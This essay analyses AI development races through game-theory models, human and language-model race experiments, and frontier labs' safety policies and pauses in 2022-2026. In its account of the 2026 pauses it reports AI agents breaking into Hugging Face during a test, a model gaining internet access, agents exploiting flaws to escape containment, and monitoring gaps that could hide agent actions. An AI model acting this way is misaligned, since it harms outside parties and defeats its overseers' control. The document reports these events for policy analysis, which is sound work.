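The assumption of a single winner matters a great deal, because a team that can recover from second place has less reason to risk a disaster to avoid falling behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits continuously. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but a lead never ends the contest. The firms can change speed or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of that research.

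For example, profits might grow by 4% a year if both firms raced, but by only 2% if both moved at half speed to keep pace with safety research. Both firms would do better at half speed if racing brought a constant risk of disaster of more than 2% a year.

Knowing this does not guarantee that the firms will slow down. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. When the danger is intermediate, racing and restraint are both possible, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other. When the danger is high, firms can sustain restraint but not constant racing. They can do this without a contract because a firm that rushes ahead gains only a temporary advantage before its rival races to catch up, and it risks the disaster in the meantime.

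Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Information about rivals therefore helps sustain restraint in this model, while it often increases the danger in Armstrong's. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other's behaviour, whereas Armstrong's teams choose only once. Advice to keep capabilities secret could therefore do harm in a long contest where firms can see a rival speeding up and respond.

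Firms might even move too slowly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a large advantage from being first can cause firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

### Safety that helps a team compete

In Armstrong's model, every precaution slows a team down. A participant in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, objected that teams might need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. If teams could reach a safety level of 0.6 without slowing down, none would have a reason to choose less, and the chance of disaster could not exceed 40%. Competition would affect only the remaining precautions. However, these might matter most, since customers can easily notice an unreliable product but may never notice a small chance of catastrophe.

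A precaution that does not slow a system down directly may still use staff and computing power that could have gone into progress. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the model, when the same resources are spread across more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed. This supports Armstrong's result that additional teams usually increase the danger.

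Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can be rational if a rival would build AGI anyway, because a firm that stayed out would still face the danger but have no chance of winning the prize.

### Deals between teams

In the two-team example, an agreement on complete safety would raise the leader's payoff by 0.6 and the follower's by 0.3. But if the leader kept to it, the follower could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and expect a payoff of almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. The agreement would therefore hold only if the follower faced a penalty of at least 0.3 for breaking it.

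If the follower alone could make a binding promise to take every precaution, the leader could do the same and still win, so it would have no reason to take risks. The follower would be better off than in the race, even though it had given up its chance of winning. But that promise would be hard to make credible, because the follower would want to break it as soon as the leader slowed down.

Sharing the prize would reduce this temptation. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses Armstrong's model to examine a commitment to share the gains from powerful AI. Suppose whichever team succeeds must give the other a sixth of the prize, and the loser gains as much from the transfer as the winner gives up. The follower can now expect 0.67 from losing to a completely safe leader, and no more than that from undercutting it. Complete safety becomes stable, and the leader keeps 0.83,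 about twice what it could expect from the race.

This solution still requires someone to enforce the payment. *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) looks for a bargain that rivals would want to keep without outside enforcement. The leader would share knowledge, and in return the follower would hold back in the race. The paper compares this bargain with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers agreed to share civilian technology with countries that promised not to seek nuclear weapons.

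### Why the outcome is unchosen

Every team in Armstrong's model chooses its own level of safety, and none makes a mistake. Yet in the two-team example, they accept at least a 60% chance of a disaster that both could have avoided without putting either at a disadvantage. Both teams would prefer a race with complete safety, so in that sense almost no one would have chosen this outcome. The researchers specify these preferences in the model, whereas historians usually have to infer them. If the disaster were human extinction, however, Assadi would not count the result as an evolutionary future.

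Whether anyone could have chosen a better outcome depends on whether the teams can make binding promises. The leader cannot secure both victory and complete safety by itself, because the follower would overtake it if it took full precautions. The follower could make it possible for the leader to have both, but only if the leader had good reason to believe that the follower would not cut its own precautions later.

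The result also would not change if different people ran the teams, provided the teams' capabilities and enmity stayed the same. But if the people in charge became less hostile and enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the leader could take every precaution. The pressure of competition in this model therefore depends on what the competitors want.

The model also starts after all the teams have decided to enter the race. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that enters because it expects a rival to do so may help create the competition it fears. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), they and Matthew Rendall apply this concern to the United States and China, and judge that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than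 people.

Real developers may also take risks for reasons other than winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience for the benefits of AI, danger that a developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Armstrong's model leaves out impatience. A developer that wanted the benefits soon might accept some danger even without rivals, and that part of the risk would be its own choice.

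## Race experiments with people and language models

In mathematical models of a race to build AI, each competitor chooses whatever serves it best. Real people may choose differently because they are cautious, resent a rival or enjoy gambling. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this in a 2026 experiment by paying volunteers to play a small race, and in a later study language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, played it too. The race adapts the round-by-round game in *To regulate or not*.

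### The rules of the race

Two participants each play the part of a company. In every round, both choose between Safe development, which moves the company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5. They can see each other's progress, earnings and previous choices. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

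A participant also earns points in each round:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Participant plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Participant plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The company that has gone further at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tie share them. A winner who played Unsafe risks a setback that wipes out all earnings from the race, while the loser runs no risk. The chance of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group of participants.

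Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If both players always choose Safe, they tie and each earns 59 points, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize. If one plays Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead, with 10.4 points from the rounds and the whole prize. The risk of a setback is 10% (a ninth of 90%), so that player's expected payoff is about 99, while the careful rival gets 8.6. A second Unsafe move would reduce the expected payoff to about 89. If both players choose Unsafe once, in the same round, they tie again and each has an expected payoff of only 54. Fernández Domingos and Han give the figure of 59, and the other figures are calculated from their rules.

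Two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 points each when the maximum risk is 90%, and about 27 when it is 60%, so both would prefer that everyone play Safe. But when the maximum risk is 10%, they can expect 61 each, slightly more than careful players get, so they would have no reason to avoid a race full of Unsafe moves.

### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online. Their main analyses cover 338 of them, in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

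The data did not support the hypotheses that the two researchers had registered before collecting it. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants played Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe, but it did not.

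After seeing these results, they added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which played Unsafe 64% of the time. A simple comparison suggests that this group took more risks than the others, but the difference is not statistically significant in the main analysis, which adjusts for participants' backgrounds and treats the two members of a pair as connected. About 69% of participants in the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

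The positive findings come from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns the researchers had not predicted. Participants were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, enough to raise the chance from 50% to 70%. But some pairs may have played Unsafe more often throughout, which would make their choices look like replies to each other. In a similar analysis that allows for such differences between pairs, the estimated effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance.

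The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. In the simplest analysis of race position, participants who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe. The estimate changes sign when the effect of position can depend on both players' previous moves, and it becomes statistically significant only when the analysis also includes the participant's first-round choice. Even then, it applies to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. The same estimates suggest that after choosing Unsafe, participants took more risks when they were ahead.

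The experiment also cannot show that competition causes unsafe play, because it never varied competition. Every participant had one rival and could win the same prize. Unsafe earned 1.4 more points than Safe in each round, whatever the rival did, so people might have chosen it often even without a race. Testing this would require a comparison group that faced the same speeds and risks but had no rival.

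### Contests that varied the competition

Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, varied competition. Each participant decided how many of 100 boxes to collect. Most boxes contained green chips, which helped to win a prize of 1,000 points, but one contained a red chip. A participant who collected that box would lose all their green chips and 50 points. Someone who collected 40 boxes therefore had a 40% chance of getting the red chip.

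Some participants competed in pairs and others in groups of eight. In half the conditions, the prize went to whoever had the most green chips. In the others, a lottery decided the winner, and each chip improved a participant's chances. The results for 178 participants, with the predictions of game theory in brackets, were:

| Average number of boxes collected | Two players | Eight players |
|---|---|---|
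| Lottery | 36 (25) | 35 (38) |
| Most chips wins | 38 (45) | 51 (61) |

People took noticeably more risk only when they both had many rivals and were guaranteed to win with even the smallest lead. Spadoni and Potters had only six groups of eight in each condition, but the difference is large compared with the variation between groups. The result partly supports the models of AI races, in which more teams usually increase the danger and luck usually reduces it. But game theory predicted that either change alone would increase risk-taking, and neither clearly did.

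Fernández Domingos and Han's race has two players, and even the smallest lead wins. The corresponding condition in the box contest produced about as much risk-taking as a two-player lottery. The comparison with the race is loose, because people in the box contest did not see their rivals' choices and so could not respond to them.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with the eight-player result. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, model a tournament in which competitors can improve their immediate performance at the risk of a large loss. The model predicts that people take more risk when they face more competitors, and that their risk-taking also depends on how close those competitors are. Gürtler and colleagues found support for these predictions in competition results and a survey of professional biathletes, who combine skiing with rifle shooting.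 Athletes choose a career in competition, though, so they may respond to rivals differently from other people.

Competition can also make people more cautious. In *Do markets encourage risk-seeking behaviour?*, Mengel and Peeters isolated the effect of trading in a market and found that it made participants less willing to take risks. They suggest that people compared their results with those of others, in a setting where one person's gamble tended to pay off when another's failed. In *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (2024), Embrey, Seel and Reiss studied contests in which participants decided when to stop gambling. They report that people seemed to have some taste for risk for its own sake, and that the incentive to beat a rival may have weakened it. Some of the Unsafe choices in the race experiment could reflect the same taste, although the gamble that participants chose beforehand did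 not predict those choices.

### A model of how strategies spread

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model to explain their results. Its players follow one of four strategies:

| Strategy | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Always Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Conditionally Safe | Safe | Copies the rival's previous move |
| Conditionally Antisocial Safe | Unsafe | Copies the rival's previous move |

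The model calculates how well each strategy does against every other, then lets a population of 100 players imitate one another. If a player using strategy B compares results with a player using strategy A, the chance of switching to A is

1 / (1 + exp[−β(f_A − f_B)]).

Here f is the expected payoff of a strategy and β measures how strongly players respond to differences in payoff. In the main setting, β is 2, so a player almost always copies someone whose payoff is several points higher. Players also occasionally switch strategies at random.

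Always Unsafe dominates the population when the maximum risk is below about 20%. Between 20% and 60%, the most common strategy starts with Unsafe and then copies. Above 60%, the most common strategy starts with Safe and then copies. Always Safe never does well, because a rival can beat it by playing Unsafe once, as in the nine-round example.

Conditionally Safe succeeds at high risk because losing the race can be better than winning it. Suppose it meets Always Unsafe in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%. It plays Safe once and then Unsafe eight times, which earns 16.6 points and leaves it half a step behind. Because it loses the race, it keeps its points. The winner collects 118.4 points but has only a 10% chance of keeping them, so its expected payoff is 11.8. Losing is better only because a setback harms nobody but the winner. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman,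 a disaster is equally bad for every team, so a team cannot protect itself by coming second.

With strong imitation and little random switching, the model predicts that players will choose Unsafe about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of maximum risk, from lowest to highest. Participants chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The researchers got closer by raising the rate of random switching to 5% and then choosing the settings that best matched the data. This version reproduces the general direction of the differences in the median participant's behaviour, including less Unsafe play at the highest risk.

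The fit is weak evidence for the model, since the researchers chose the strategies after analysing the same decisions. None of the four strategies depends directly on being ahead or behind, so the model can show how copying a rival might keep unsafe behaviour going, but it does not test whether people take risks because they fear losing.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, researchers reported how seven language models played this race: two small models from OpenAI, three Gemini models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. They also reanalysed the human data and reproduced the earlier estimates almost exactly. This confirms the original calculations but does not repeat the experiment with new participants.

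The researchers first tested whether a model could follow the game by putting 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of the questions about the rules and all of those about the points for a single round. But it was right only 37% of the time when working out the current state of the race, 22% when updating that state after another move, and 17% when calculating an expected payoff. A model can therefore answer questions about the rules and make legal moves without keeping track of who is winning. The seven models may have done better, but their moves alone are not enough to establish that.

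The wording of the game also affected the choices. In one check, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and described the same race through several stories. Six of the stories led to different choices from a neutral description when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. The model had failed a comprehension test for this version, so the researchers do not treat its choices as attempts to win the race.

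In two-player races, the seven models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the Gemini models, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5.4-nano's share was close to the human one, but its sequences of moves differed from people's, and it responded much less than they did to its rival's last move.

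An average across risk levels would be misleading for Claude Opus 5, which chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its rival's previous move predicted its next move very well, but this isn't enough to show that it was reciprocating. The rival was a copy of the same model facing the same risk, so both could make the same choices without responding to each other.

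The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of players increased. Each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and larger groups also had different payoffs and a longer description of the game. The experiment had no matching two-player condition, so these races don't show the effect of adding a third player.

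When the instructions added no description of the company's executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When they described an executive willing to take large risks, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. The researchers suspect the rules caused this reversal, because a player who has often chosen Unsafe is more likely to be in front. The same problem makes race position hard to interpret in the human experiment.

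These instructions had a much larger effect than race position. The researchers tested six descriptions of the executive, from very cautious to very willing to take risks, on five of the seven models. Moving from the first description to the last raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points. The result of competition in this game therefore depended on who was playing. With the same rules and prize, some models went from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe because someone had changed their instructions.

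## What AI companies did under competition, 2022 to 2026

The few companies that train the most capable AI models are known in the industry as frontier developers. Between 2022 and 2026, the leading ones included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At each company, a few executives and directors could release a model, hold it back or rewrite the safety rules. Their decisions are better evidence than laboratory games of how people behave when the stakes are high. But the causes of those decisions are harder to identify, because nobody can rerun these years without the competition.

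### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but had offered it to only a small number of people. In December, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI research, Jeff Dean, said that Google's models were as good as OpenAI's, but that the company should act "more conservatively than a small startup" because mistakes could damage its reputation (Techyes, 2022).

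Google became less cautious within weeks. A New York Times article, republished by Khaleej Times, describes the change based on internal slides and two people who knew the plans. Pichai declared a "code red" and invited Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to review its AI strategy. The company planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. Through a new fast-track process called the Green Lane, it pushed the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. According to the slides, Google would also "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted.

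The slides are good evidence of competitive adoption, because Google's managers wrote them for colleagues at about the time they made the decisions. They show that Google changed its standards as well as its schedule. Google concluded from its own analysis that its technology was worse than OpenAI's at identifying hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content. It made accuracy and safety priorities for the search chatbot, but for other products it aimed to curb hate and toxicity rather than prevent them.

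Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The next day, Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January, presented a chatbot version of its search engine, Bing. Google's advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Releasing a chatbot did put Google's reputation at risk, but the company had come to fear ChatGPT more. Its $149 billion search business had not yet suffered, so Google was responding to a threat it expected.

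Anthropic had also held back. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Neither company's restraint kept chatbots from the public for long, because OpenAI could also build one and was willing to release it first. Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported in February 2023 that some of OpenAI's leaders had worried that another company would release a chatbot before they did.

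### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Competition can also spread precautions. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons. The company promised not to train or release models beyond a threshold without adequate safeguards. It hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and Anthropic (2026) claimed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, although Google DeepMind took about eight.

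These early promises were fairly easy to keep. Anthropic first activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 and reported that the cost was reasonable. Rules that might delay a valuable model are harder to keep, and both OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs depend partly on what rivals do.

OpenAI revised its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The framework requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model with High capability, meaning it could make existing routes to severe harm easier. Models with Critical capability, which could open up new routes, also need safeguards during development. An internal safety group advises on whether the safeguards are adequate, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

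OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

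The promise to stay more protective matters because a company that kept it could not take fewer precautions than its rivals, the way teams do in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. However, the least careful developer would still set the minimum level of safety for everyone else, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met its conditions.

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause, regardless of what its rivals did, if it lacked adequate safeguards. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

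Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

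The new policy keeps some commitments that depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable, highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained catastrophic risk | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
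| Strong evidence that a rival has a better precaution, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close rival with weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that situation, although the race model suggests that caution is most likely to fail when the lead is narrow. The situation may also be common, because a single close rival cancels the first promise and a single careless one cancels the second.

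Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the problem it described, so it changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do. It also gave reasons that had little to do with competition. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the US government had been slow to act on safety. One company might also be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that nobody could yet protect a model from the most capable state hackers.

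GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could lead to expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new version weakens that incentive by requiring less of the company. It also requires regular public risk reports, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve the outside experts who review them.

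### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Within six months, OpenAI had paused some of its training without waiting for its rivals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the company might need to pace AI development, according to Forkast.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities and that it would slow the model's development. A White House official said OpenAI had told the US government voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of such abilities.

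Several interruptions followed at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some affected pre-training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Others affected reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful results.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | To secure its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in |
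| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To gather more evidence that its models behave safely |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | To improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably models behave as intended |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September | A model in training had gained limited internet access |
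| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To strengthen safeguards, with no particular incident behind the delay |

None of these was a complete halt. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August, and Anthropic continued smaller research projects in November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected those projects to make up for some of the delay. Even so, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research from the restrictions. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

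It is hard to tell whether rivals gained from the slowdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI released it two days later with limits on its hacking abilities, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Because the slowdown ended in a major release, it may have done little harm to the company's market position.

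A pause sets a company back more when its lead is small. If a company is six months ahead of its closest rival, an 11-day pause uses up about 6% of the lead and a six-week pause about 23%. If it is only a month ahead, a six-week pause would be long enough for the rival to overtake it. OpenAI and Anthropic probably also lost less ground because they both slowed some of their work at around the same time.

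The September pause led to repairs. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the systems that were supposed to contain them. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed training on 1 October.

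Outside checks were less reassuring. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate the safety of AI systems, reported on 22 October that a review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this.

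OpenAI also decided not to release a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do. That is a danger to the public, but it is also a defect customers would notice, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to wait.

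The break-in had given OpenAI reasons of its own to be careful. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents. A developer in that position bears much of the harm that its haste causes, so the pauses are weak evidence that companies would slow down to prevent harm that fell mainly on others.

Some of the delay may be lasting. In a policy paper of November 2026, OpenAI described "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. OpenAI accepted that safety cases would slow its releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. If the report is right, OpenAI has taken on a regular delay that a rival could avoid.

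### Attempts to slow down together

A rule that applies to every company reduces the risk that one will fall behind by slowing down alone. The US government showed in mid-2026 that it could restrain more than one developer at a time. Citing national security, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. It also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported the end of the restrictions on Anthropic at the start of July.

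Anthropic then promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. According to Fortune (2026), it also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, or ways to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI later reported working with other companies on a similar scale. Rivals can cooperate on projects like this fairly easily because none of them has to give up a lead.

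Amodei asked for more on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that they coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, posted that "Dario is right".

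Others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested three days later that the industry did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Donald Trump argued that a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it in court, and these measures do not set a pace for development.

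The accord still seems to have influenced OpenAI. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. OpenAI said the work supported its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* took this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act.

Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer, which would give evaluators the same access as employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of this pledge. One of the four organisations, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what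 it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

The United States and China have agreed on even less. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on superintelligence (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could help prevent misunderstandings in a crisis, but it doesn't assure developers in either country that those in the other will slow down.

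On 30 November, Amodei published a second part of his essay, in which he announced Anthropic's six-week delay and called for federal law because voluntary measures would not bind every company. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), his proposals would require developers to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it, and would let a regulator block the release of a model that was too dangerous. A few hours after Amodei published the essay, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people.

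The timing of the costly delay may have mattered, because Anthropic announced it 11 days after listing on the stock market and raising $81.3 billion. A law would also restrict Anthropic's competitors. Amodei's support for one could therefore reflect a sincere wish for safety, like that of hockey players who want a helmet rule, but it could also reflect the interests of a leading company that had the money to comply.

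### What experts expect from competition

A survey from before these events gives some idea of how much experts think precautions could help. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts assessed 24 risks over the next five years, each rating the severity of those in their own field.

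One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and use AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity rating was 3.49 out of 5, the same as for dangerous AI capabilities and for AI weapons and cyberattacks. If organisations and governments took no additional precautions, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

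They then considered a world in which organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points to 7%, a reduction of more than half. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by a similar amount, from 21.5% to 12%.

The experts may therefore regard racing as easier to control than many other serious risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that higher initial estimates had more room to fall. That cannot fully explain the result, since the estimate for competitive dynamics started lower than the one for dangerous capabilities and fell by about as much. The researchers also described the precautions only briefly, so one expert may have pictured a few voluntary standards and another an international treaty.

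The figures summarise experts' beliefs and do not measure how companies behave. In their comments, experts said that race pressures and the advantages of moving first contribute to the most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer that slows down takes the whole loss while society gets most of the benefit. Many of the experts are also co-authors of the study. Its authors include The Anh Han, who builds mathematical models of AI races, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a prominent critic of talk about such races. Some of the experts may expect race pressure because they know the models, in which case the survey isn't independent evidence for the models.

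### The race as a pressure and as an excuse

The leaders of AI companies often say that competition forces their choices. If they are right, replacing them would change little, because anyone in their position would have to keep up. Or a small number of people may be doing what they want and citing competition as their reason.

Critics of race rhetoric have defended a version of the second view for years. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages fear and discourages cooperation. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh extended the warning to the supposed race with China.

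Rendall and colleagues give examples of this language in the United States. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI with broadly human-level abilities. Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In August 2026, Zuckerberg called for measures that would speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals, which would also help Meta.

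A company's public reasons for a decision are hard to assess when the decision serves several purposes. In June 2026, users objected that Claude Fable 5 gave weaker answers to some requests without telling them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would continue to restrict some requests, partly because its terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems and partly because foreign adversaries might use the models to improve their own AI or chips. The restriction protects Anthropic's business and, by its account, American security, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

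OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023 showed that competition for staff can limit a board's power. The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. The crisis is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when the decision-maker changes, but it reveals little about how a more cautious leader would have run the company, because the board's stated complaint was not about the speed of development.

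The events of 2026 fit less well with the view that leaders have no choice. Anthropic had argued that a developer that paused alone might make the world less safe. Yet OpenAI twice paused part of its work without an agreement from its rivals, and Anthropic later delayed its flagship model. Zuckerberg and Amodei disagreed about whether their industry needed to slow down. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and no leading company tested whether it could stop for a year and still compete.

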